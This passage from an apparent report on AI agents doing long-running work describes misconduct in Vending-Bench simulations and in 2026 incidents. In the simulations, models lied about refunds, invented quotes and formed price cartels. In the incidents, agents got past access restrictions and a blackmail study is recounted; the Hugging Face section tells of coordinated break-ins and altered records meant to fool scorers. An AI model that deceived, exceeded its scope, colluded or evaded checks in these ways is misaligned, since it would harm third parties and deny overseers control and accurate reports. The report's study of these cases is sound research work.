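Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the agent's working memory filled up. Long tasks did cause trouble, but through confusion. They also point out that many scenarios of dangerous AI require a system that can acquire money, so improvements that make an agent a better shopkeeper would also make a misaligned agent more dangerous.

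Project Vend tested the same idea in a real office. Anthropic had Claude run a small shop there because it thinks the economic value of AI depends on whether models can work for days or weeks without human help. According to Radio Royal, Claude invented many facts and once promised to meet customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. By Carlsmith's definition, these errors were incompetence rather than misalignment.

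Andon Labs later installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, while people could restock the machines for a fee. The machines are a better test of usefulness than of misconduct, because the sums are small and customers can complain on the office's messaging system.

### Later agents made more money and broke rules

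The newer version lasts a simulated year and adds difficulties such as adversarial suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The prompt tells the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance by the end of the year.

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,018, compared with Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478, partly by telling a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. It also got a 40% discount from a supplier after telling the firm that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month from that firm alone, although it had been ordering elsewhere. At the end of the year it listed unpaid refunds among its successful strategies, according to Claude World's summary of Andon Labs' findings.

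In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run rival machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also reported that the model steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied this months later in the simulation.

The table gives what Andon Labs later reported about other models.

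| Model | Conduct | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Almost no misconduct | Won its Arena round with lower prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena |
| Claude Fable 5 | Started every cartel in five Arena runs, and invented a rival quote to press a supplier | Finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena |
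| Claude Opus 5 | Invented quotes, joined price-fixing schemes and broke 11 truces | Averaged $11,182 alone, the best score at the time, and came second in the Arena |

Misconduct and profit don't rise together across these models. GPT-5.5 won simply by undercutting the others, as Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson explained in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Opus 4.8 misbehaved less than its predecessors and earned less, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) attributes much of the drop in earnings to poor business sense. The model sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it often left its machine mostly empty.

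The differences in conduct also rest on few runs. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports further business simulations in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. Even after Andon Labs adjusted for this, Fable 5's rate of price-coordination emails was more than double that of Opus 4.8.

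### Horizon, competition or the instruction to maximise profit

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 ran the same business under the same rules, but GPT-5.5 engaged in almost no misconduct while Fable 5 kept proposing cartels. The length of the work can't explain this difference, which presumably comes from how their developers trained them. Andon Labs thinks models learn to misbehave when their training rewards it, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the training.

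Length could still matter because a longer job offers more chances to misbehave. Suppose an agent that hasn't yet lied has a 1% chance of lying each day. It would lie at least once in 7% of one-week runs and 97% of one-year runs, with the same goals and character in both. An employer would have good reason to care about the higher rate, but that rate wouldn't show that the agent had developed long-term aims.

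Cartels are different, because they depend on how far ahead the members look. Suppose two machines each earn $10 a day in a price war and $15 a day under a truce, and either could earn $20 on the day it breaks the truce, after which the war resumes. With T days left, keeping the truce earns 15T and breaking it today earns 20 + 10(T − 1), so the truce is worth keeping only if

15T > 10T + 10

which means that more than two days must remain. An agent that cared only about today's takings would have no reason to keep to the cartel. A longer goal span therefore makes price-fixing more attractive, and it also makes an agent more reluctant to break its word. Opus 5 often broke it anyway. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports two broken truces for the GPT model in the same contest and one for Kimi.

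An AI model needs competitors to form a cartel, but not to commit other kinds of misconduct. Opus 4.6 apparently lied to suppliers and withheld refunds in the version without rivals. Those lies are easier to blame on the instruction to do whatever it takes. A person can bluff at poker and be honest elsewhere, and an AI model might similarly treat the simulation as a game that allows deception.

The models' written reasoning partly supports this. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of a simulation. Cohen, who wants governments to ban capable long-term planning agents, expected a system to behave well once it detected a test, but here detecting one seems to have led to worse behaviour. Detection sometimes had the opposite effect on Opus 4.8, which considered what penalties the simulation might contain and then declined to collude.

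The game defence has a weakness, however. In one run, Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then later considered proposing it under the name "market stabilization". It also refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to get it to. A player who believed that nothing in the game mattered would have little reason to refuse one kind of misconduct while considering another. Andon Labs speculates that the difference depends on how easily people could detect each kind, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

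Profit alone is a poor measure of misconduct. According to *AutoVend* (2026), several similar tests score an agent mainly by the money it accumulates. That total rises whether the agent sets good prices or withholds refunds, so someone has to read the transcripts to tell the difference. One of the tests, Business Arena, attributes gains and losses to particular actions, which could help researchers measure how much profit came from lying.

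### When something blocks the goal

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a post about experiments that put an obstacle in the way of a model's goal. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of it. Models from every major developer that Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to do harm when they faced such an obstacle and had enough autonomy. They attempted blackmail and corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios they took actions that could have led to a death. Anthropic attributed this to strategic reasoning rather than error.

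The setting is contrived. The researchers built a situation with a threatened goal and a harmful way to protect it, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. An experiment like this can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model would try it in ordinary work, when it finds no compromising secret in the inbox and could ask someone for help.

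The blackmail also required very little foresight, because the model was trying to prevent something imminent. Anthropic suggests that a system could one day act against people who pose a more distant threat, but did not test this. The result therefore supports the claim that threatening a model's goal can lead to misconduct, but does not show whether goals that extend further into the future would make the misconduct worse.

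Opus 4.6 did something milder on a much shorter task during testing. Researchers asked it to submit a change to GitHub without giving it the necessary credentials, and it found another user's access token and used it without permission. The task involved no rivals, and long-term planning would not have helped. The behaviour looks like the general skill at getting past obstacles that Soares's defenders worry about, applied to a safeguard.

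### Deception from a single message

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used only short tasks. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write one message at a time, either a sales pitch for a product, a statement for a political candidate or a social media post about a news story. Twenty simulated readers, each with a different personality, chose between two messages, and training then reinforced the winning message.

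El and Zou used two training methods. One trained the model only on the winning messages, and the other also trained it to predict the readers' comments. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for false or harmful content. The table shows results for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean training had not helped.

| Message and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before | After |
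|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78. El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful, and the training didn't require deception. Deception presumably helped the models win over readers, who had no way to check the claims. El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

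The sales effects are small in absolute terms. With 1,024 test products, Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27, and Qwen's from about nine to 13. Qwen became more misleading without selling noticeably more, so its deception can't have been a side effect of greater success. Llama's disinformation on social media fell after training. The paper's abstract reports larger trade-offs for sales and elections, but it pairs gains from one model or method with misconduct from another. The clearest result is for Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled as the model became more popular.

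Training a model on readers' approval can therefore make it less honest even when it writes only one paragraph. A system that only drafts the hospital's press releases could become less honest in the same way.

### Whether longer reasoning produces a steadier aim

The most worrying failure in Carlsmith's account is a system that holds on to a wrong goal and pursues it patiently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether today's models fail in this way or simply do something different each time. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

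error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call variance as a share of total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 when the model always makes the same mistake and 1 when its mistakes have no pattern.

Suppose a model has to estimate how many days a section of the hospital's pipework will take, and the right answer is 10.

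| Answers over many attempts | Average squared error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 6, half 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Half 10, half 14 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

A model with a hidden reason to exaggerate the time would give answers like those in the top row. If the model were only confused, its answers would look more like those in the middle row, and averaging many of them would give the right estimate.

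Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every group of tasks, the models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear.

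In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, the models improved faster at identifying the target than at moving towards it consistently. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. A scheming AI would have to pursue one hidden goal through thousands of steps, and these models have trouble staying consistent on far shorter tasks.

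This is real evidence against coherent long-term scheming by models of that generation, but there are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily. One is that error-incoherence measures the share of error due to variance, so bias can grow while its share falls. If total error doubles and variance's share rises from 40% to 60%, the error due to bias still grows by a third.

Longer reasoning also may not cause the inconsistency. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question and found that the longer ones were more erratic. But a model that starts out confused might both reason for longer and answer unpredictably. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, every model except Sonnet 4 made slightly more consistent errors.

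The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training rewarded roughly what people wanted. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors will dominate as models become more capable. Rewarding readers' approval, as El and Zou did, is a good example of rewarding the wrong thing.

### Simulated security tests

Security testers also check whether a model stays within its assignment. Socket, a security vendor, reports in its blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that in OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. But OpenAI's system card for Astra describes independent evaluations in which the model attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities.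 The launch announcement left these findings out, so a buyer who read only that might conclude that Astra reliably keeps to its assignment.

These results show another limit of measuring consistency across attempts. If each run is scored only on whether it contains misconduct, which happens with probability p, the average squared error is p and the bias part is p². Error-incoherence is then 1 − p, which is 0.52 at Sol's rate of 48% and 0.9 for a model that misbehaves in one run in ten. The measure would therefore class a larger share of misconduct as scatter when misconduct is rarer. Yet an agent that creates a fake identity is probably following some plan within that run, even if its misconduct is unpredictable from one run to the next.

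That purpose may be the one the agent was assigned. After a separate incident on the live internet, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI, attributed an agent's behaviour to persistent pursuit of its assigned objective, IT Brief UK reports. Such behaviour would not require the agent to have an aim of its own.

### Which causes the tests can separate

| Possible cause | Closest test | What else could explain the result |
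|---|---|---|
| Task length | *The Hot Mess of AI*, which compares longer and shorter attempts at the same question | Confusion could cause both longer reasoning and erratic answers |
| Goal span | None | Vending-Bench 2 gives every agent a one-year target, and the blackmail scenario involves an imminent event |
| Competition | Vending-Bench Arena, compared with the version without rivals | Rivals add pressure, but they also give the agent someone to collude with |
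| Reward pressure | *Moloch's Bargain*, which compares models before and after training | The reward came from beating another message, so competition and reward changed together |

Researchers could use Vending-Bench 2 to separate the effects of all four factors. They could give copies of one model the same shop and vary the length of the simulation (a month or a year), the target (each week's takings or the final balance), whether rivals share the site, and whether the model is told to maximize profit or just to run a sound business. Five runs of each of the 16 resulting versions would give 80 runs, so researchers could compare 40 runs with rivals to 40 without, and do the same for each of the other factors. That would be enough to confirm a gap as large as the one between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

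According to TechFeed, a run uses at most about 100 million tokens (short pieces of text), so the whole experiment would need at most about 8 billion. The researchers would also have to count lies per simulated month rather than per run, because an agent that runs a shop for a year has 12 times as long to lie as one that runs it for a month.

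## Incidents with agents on long-running work

The agents in Vending-Bench could cheat only simulated customers. In 2026, agents from several AI companies worked for hours or days on computers that could reach the internet, often because of a setup mistake, and some did real harm by breaking into other organisations' systems. Nobody designed these incidents as experiments, so their causes are harder to separate.

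### A model that kept trying

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods. When staff began using it, it misbehaved in ways OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company paused access.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) links the incidents to the model's persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a limit on what they could access, but this one often kept trying.

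In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, and it found a good one. It had been told to post the results only on Slack, but the benchmark's public instructions called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on its access, then published the method on GitHub. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but several record-setting entries by other participants used the method. The useful result and the unauthorised publication both came from the model's persistence, and neither required an aim beyond finishing the task.

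In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When an automated check blocked it, it worked around the check and told the user it was doing so. A system with a secret long-term plan would presumably have hidden the workaround.

OpenAI concluded that it could no longer approve or block actions one at a time, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would approve. Before restoring access, it added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. It also turned the failures into new tests and made long runs easier for users to inspect. Its models had been worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and training them to remember better reduced the misconduct, so some of it may have been closer to forgetfulness than to misalignment.

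OpenAI checked the monitor by rerunning a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That rating seems too low in one case, where the model issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no harm only because it timed out.

OpenAI reported no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks after access returned. It published the report on July 20, the same day it linked its own agents to a break-in at another company.

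### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 7, OpenAI resumed testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a specified flaw in a program into a working attack. It ran tens of thousands of agents, some for several days, without the safeguards in the versions its customers use. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but on July 8 some began leaving one another messages on a shared internal service.

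By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They attribute about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

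The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until July 19, when a different internal model was involved in compromising OpenAI's own systems, according to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*.

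METR judged that the attacks were mainly aimed at understanding the scorer, the program that marks the agents' work. It had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 of the attackers. Of these, 97 mentioned the scorer and 89 also mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records, though METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. The main aim was to understand the scorer for about 60% and to find solutions or records for about 30%, but METR says the two were often hard to tell apart.

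The attack was also unnecessary. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, notes in a summary with the same title that within four hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got their answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed at once. The agents' aim was misaligned because they pursued a pass mark instead of showing what they could do, but their belief about the scorer was an ordinary mistake.

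Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their assignment. One wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another refused to take part. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that actually did.

People also missed chances to stop the agents. In late June, OpenAI's staff traced unusual activity to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the shared service as a message board, but the staff on duty advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

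In November, Stuart Russell, one of the researchers who want governments to control long-term planning agents, called these events a "significant loss of control", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. At OpenAI, people could have stopped the agents, but for 11 days they didn't know they needed to.

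### Impossible tasks and long runs

No model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

An impossible task changes whether breaking the rules pays. Suppose an agent has a probability p of finishing a job in the permitted way. Going outside its assignment would use up a share c of its effort, which lowers p in proportion, but would add a probability q of passing by other means. Its overall chance of passing rises only if

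q > c × p

If p is 60% and the detour takes half the effort, q must be more than 30%. If p is zero, any q above zero is enough. How far ahead the agent's goals extend makes no difference. This assumes that nothing in the agent's objective counts against breaking the rules, and training ought to change that.

OpenAI's training seems to have rewarded cheating in some cases. One agent had to recreate a piece of software by testing a hidden copy. It got hold of the copy, submitted it as its own work, and was rewarded. OpenAI reviewed the records and found that this kind of cheating increased during the training runs that contributed to the break-in. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

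Run length also seems to have mattered. OpenAI set different limits on how much agents could reason, and agents with higher limits were more likely to use the message board. This is better evidence than a comparison of runs that happened to be long or short, because OpenAI chose the limits. However, more reasoning also gives an agent more chances to come across the board, even if it doesn't change the agent's goals.

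### How the agents cooperated

The agents organised themselves without a manager. The one that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer divided up the work and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work from the newcomer, either directly or through other agents.

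The agents also developed rules about who owned a piece of work and who could veto it. One agent asked whether it should email a researcher for access to private data. Another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied. The rules worked less well when an agent proposed a riskier step and left about 40 seconds for objections.

Some agents ran experiments that could end their own runs, giving up their chance of passing to get information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One agent with a very large budget hesitated, then decided that its chances were probably already close to zero and wrote, "Sacrifice rational."

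METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, but METR couldn't tell how much coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The group had not found a general way to fool the scorer by July 13. This is evidence that hundreds of copies of an AI can organise a project, but not that they have passed the threshold in Imas and colleagues' model, beyond which adding workers always raises output per worker.

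OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks the habit spread to unofficial channels. If so, the training that companies need to get the economic gains of coordination also made this incident more likely. The message board also let the project outlast many of the agents in it, because newcomers could read what earlier ones had learned. The group could therefore pursue a goal for longer than any of its members.

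### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs in a UK AI Security Institute study.

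Australia has opened a forensic investigation because an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a government server and wrote files to it, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. So misconduct can hold back AI's economic benefits even when it harms nobody outside the company.

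In October, the research company Trajectory Labs told agents to get the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account based on BleepingComputer's reporting, says about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, and some posed as staff. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The researchers had not told the agents to break into anything but had repeatedly told them never to stop or give up, so the agents' persistence came at least partly from their instructions.

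A case that OpenAI disclosed on November 18 fits this pattern least. Hindustan Times reports that after its working memory was reset, an agent wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. If copying the email would not have helped with the agent's task, persistence can't explain why it wrote the scripts.

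### Which risk properties appeared

| Property | What the incidents show |
|---|---|
| Persistence | Present. OpenAI's models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task |
| Exceeding scope | Present, often after an agent had noted the limit in its own reasoning |
| Joint action | Present, with about 700 agents in one attack |
| Gathering resources | Present. 66 of the 100 attackers in METR's sample mentioned a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials |
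| Strategic awareness | Partly present. Some agents altered records of their own actions to fool the scorer, but they rarely considered how people would react |
| Resisting shutdown | Not seen. Some agents risked ending their own runs to help the others |
| Stable long-term aims | Not seen. The motives METR found concerned the tests in progress |

The agents' willingness to end their own runs is less reassuring than it looks, because many of those that volunteered thought their attempts had already failed. An agent that thought it could still succeed might behave differently.

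A later OpenAI experiment provides better evidence against stable aims. The models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's products use. An aim that changes this much with the instructions is probably not a lasting aim of the system's own. Even so, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of 700 attackers, and it took only one agent to start the message board that the others joined.

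METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. There were so many records that METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it gave a misleading account.

### Whether ordinary work would produce the same conduct

Most of these agents were taking security tests, which reward skill at breaking into computers, and OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards to measure that skill. Agents that keep a firm's accounts or help care for patients would do different work, presumably under tighter controls. Several of the incidents also began with a mistake in the test environment, such as a connection that should not have existed.

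Publicly disclosed incidents can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many long runs ended without trouble or how many incidents went unreported. Manifold Security, a security company, lists 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median delay before disclosure was 70 days and that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

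The trouble at OpenAI began with tasks that did not involve hacking. In May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach, and it tried to break through the restriction. Days later, another agent could not reach a protein database it needed and left a note asking other agents to upload the file. Similar obstacles are common in office work, where files are missing, links are broken, and firms often set permissions badly.

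Suppose a hospital asks an agent to fill every nursing shift for the next month without exceeding anyone's legal hours, but has too few nurses. A useful agent would report that this can't be done. An agent that had learned never to give up might falsify the recorded hours instead, even if its only aim were to complete the rota.

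## Doing long projects without one long-horizon agent

A hospital wing that takes four years to build can open even if the pipefitters and electricians care only about their own jobs. But throughout those four years, the project needs a plan, a record of finished work, and someone determined to see the wing open. The plan and the record could be documents, and the determination could come from the hospital's board. AI could then do most of the work without any AI system having an aim that outlasts its current task.

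### Services with limited tasks

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that researchers have pictured advanced AI too much as a single mind with goals. He expects a large collection of AI services instead, including services that develop new services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

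Drexler's main example of planning is engineering design. Suppose the board wants a new ward. One system discusses it with the board and writes an informal description. Another turns the description into technical specifications, which the board can correct. A third generates possible designs, simulates them, scores them against the specifications and tries again. Good designs go into a shared library, and people decide which one to build. No component has the task of getting the ward built. Drexler notes that human engineers already divide design work in much this way. He also thinks developers will remove components that do anything beyond their task, because the extra activity wastes computing power. Carlsmith's comparison with furniture making suggests instead that one general planner might cost less than dozens of specialised services.

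An adviser can still manipulate the person who chooses. Drexler's remedy is to change what developers optimise the adviser for. Suppose an honest proposal would save the hospital $100,000, but the board has a 50% chance of accepting it. Another proposal would save $80,000, and the board has a 90% chance of accepting it because the adviser leaves out its main risk. An adviser optimised for money saved would prefer the misleading proposal, which saves $72,000 on average, to the honest one, which saves $50,000 on average. An adviser optimised for what each proposal would save if accepted would prefer the honest one, and would gain nothing by hiding a risk.

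This depends on a sound estimate of what each proposal would save, and checking that estimate may take years. If vendors compete for satisfied customers instead, the incentive to mislead returns. Drexler expects competition to favour appealing advice over good advice, much as it favours attention-grabbing news stories whether or not they are true.

Drexler accepts that a collection of services able to build almost any AI system could also build a long-horizon agent for a customer who wanted one. He expects people to have very capable security services by then, but these would help only if they were in place before the agent was built.

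### A predictor that does not act

Drexler's services can include small agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a building block with no agency, called Scientist AI. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals. People could use it for research, including research on safer AI, or to check the actions that AI agents propose. A forecast can change what it predicts, as when an election forecast sways voters. To avoid this, the system could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world.

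Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how such a system would work:

1. Software rewrites raw sources so that they record who claimed what. If a supplier emails that the valves will arrive on Tuesday, the training data would state that the supplier wrote this on a certain date, not that the valves will arrive on Tuesday. Apart from measurements, computations and proofs, almost everything counts as a claim. The system should then treat people's goals as evidence to explain instead of imitating them.
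2. Developers train a model, the Predictor, to estimate how likely a statement is to be true given all this evidence. Training never rewards the model for what happens after someone uses a prediction. For harder questions, another model can suggest intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof, and the Predictor estimates those too.
3. Ordinary code, which people can read and audit, decides what to do with the predictions. Before releasing an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely the answer is to cause certain harms.

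The harm check compares log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. Suppose the Predictor estimates a 1% chance of a serious accident if the system releases a construction plan and a 0.1% chance if it releases nothing. The log-odds differ by about 2.3, so the code would withhold the plan if the limit were 2 and release it if the limit were 3.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To get harmful answers past the check, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible Predictors would do this by chance, and that nothing in training would favour those few. The proof covers hidden goals but not honest mistakes or misuse. It also depends heavily on rewriting sources, for which the paper gives requirements but no finished method.

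A programmer could build an agent from the Predictor by writing a loop around it. The code could have the Predictor estimate how likely the wing is to open on time after each of 50 possible next steps. It would then carry out the best step and repeat the process. The system would pursue a goal for four years, even though the Predictor itself would still have none. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor as part of an agentic system.

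The board could at least read the aim in the code and change it. But the loop could choose dangerous means. It would take control of the hospital's bank account if that made an on-time opening more likely and the harm check didn't cover that action.

### People keep the plan

Companies already use another arrangement, in which people set the aims and AI agents carry out tasks that last hours or days. Drexler distinguishes three ways for people to be involved. They can participate in the process, which can delay it, guide it by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitor it for trouble so that someone can intervene. He argues that guidance and monitoring need not slow basic AI research. He expects work that directly affects the world to require much more human involvement, and building a hospital wing is that kind of work.

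Drexler doubts that competition will force people to hand over strategic decisions to AI. Machines have to react by themselves in missile defence or high-speed trading, but strategy leaves time to think. He writes, "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options." People can also approve fast responses in advance. The United States revised its nuclear strategy over decades, yet the strategy provides for immediate retaliation. A hospital board could decide in January that software may switch to a second supplier in July if the price is within 5% of the original.

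His argument is strongest for a few large decisions. A building project also involves thousands of medium-sized ones, and people may stop reading what they approve, as some code reviewers may have done at the company He and colleagues studied. A project director who approves 50 changes a day without reading them is in charge of the plan in name only.

In an economic model by Imas and colleagues, people have a role coordinating AI when AI is better than everyone at coding and writing but coordinates only as well as the average person. Human coordinators then work alongside AI copies and earn more than human specialists, 0.48 against 0.39. Both groups earn far less than before AI arrived, when coordinators earned 2.41 and specialists 4.15.

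| Design | What it could supply | What it leaves to others | How long-horizon agency could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | Dexterity, schedules, and plans in the form of options | Choosing among the options and deciding what to ask for next | A customer orders a long-horizon agent, or services that use one another's outputs start to act like one |
| Scientist AI | Judgment, such as forecasts and the choice of experiments, and checks on other systems | All action, including dexterity and negotiation | Code keeps asking for the best next step and carrying it out |
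| Human direction of AI agents | Most tasks that an agent can finish in hours or days, including some checking | Priorities, disputes and the overall plan | People approve suggestions without reading them, or tell agents to succeed at any cost |

### Running the hospital wing on services

Suppose the board uses Drexler's design. A human project director keeps the plan, a document that lists every task and its dependencies and gives the reasons for the main choices. AI services do the drawing, ordering, scheduling and inspection, and each stops when it delivers its result.

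In month 14, the company supplying the oxygen valves goes bankrupt. The ordering service finished its job months ago, so it isn't tracking the delivery. The director needs another service that runs every night, compares the plan with deliveries, inspections and news about suppliers, estimates the chance of opening on time, and then stops. When the estimate falls from 80% to 55%, the director gets an alert. A planning service draws up several options with their costs and risks, and the director picks one.

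The check runs every night for four years, but each run pursues its aim for only a few minutes. It can detect that the project is falling behind the plan, but not that the plan has become a bad idea. If a new clinic across town halves the demand for beds, the check will still report good progress on the wing, even if the hospital no longer needs it. The board would have to ask for a new demand forecast now and then and be willing to act on it.

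The project can also lose information whenever one service hands work to another.

| Handoff | What the next service receives | What may go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with nurses to ward design | A list of requirements | Which requirements the nurses cared about most |
| Ward design to pipe drawings | Room plans with the valve panels in the corridor | The reason: alarms beside the beds would wake patients |
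| Pipe drawings to ordering | Valve sizes and quantities | That a slightly smaller valve would also do |
| Old supplier to new supplier | The order | A spoken promise to deliver in stages |

If the replacement valves are too bulky for the corridor, a service that has only the drawings might move them beside the beds. The new drawing could pass every technical check, and the mistake might become apparent only after patients moved in. A single AI system that had worked on the project from the start might remember the alarms. A good written record of the reasons for the design would provide much of the same advantage.

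If services could write instructions for their successors into the shared record, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board, the services as a group might drift towards an aim that nobody chose. One precaution would be to let services record results and reasons but allow only the director to add tasks.

### A million steps without a mistake

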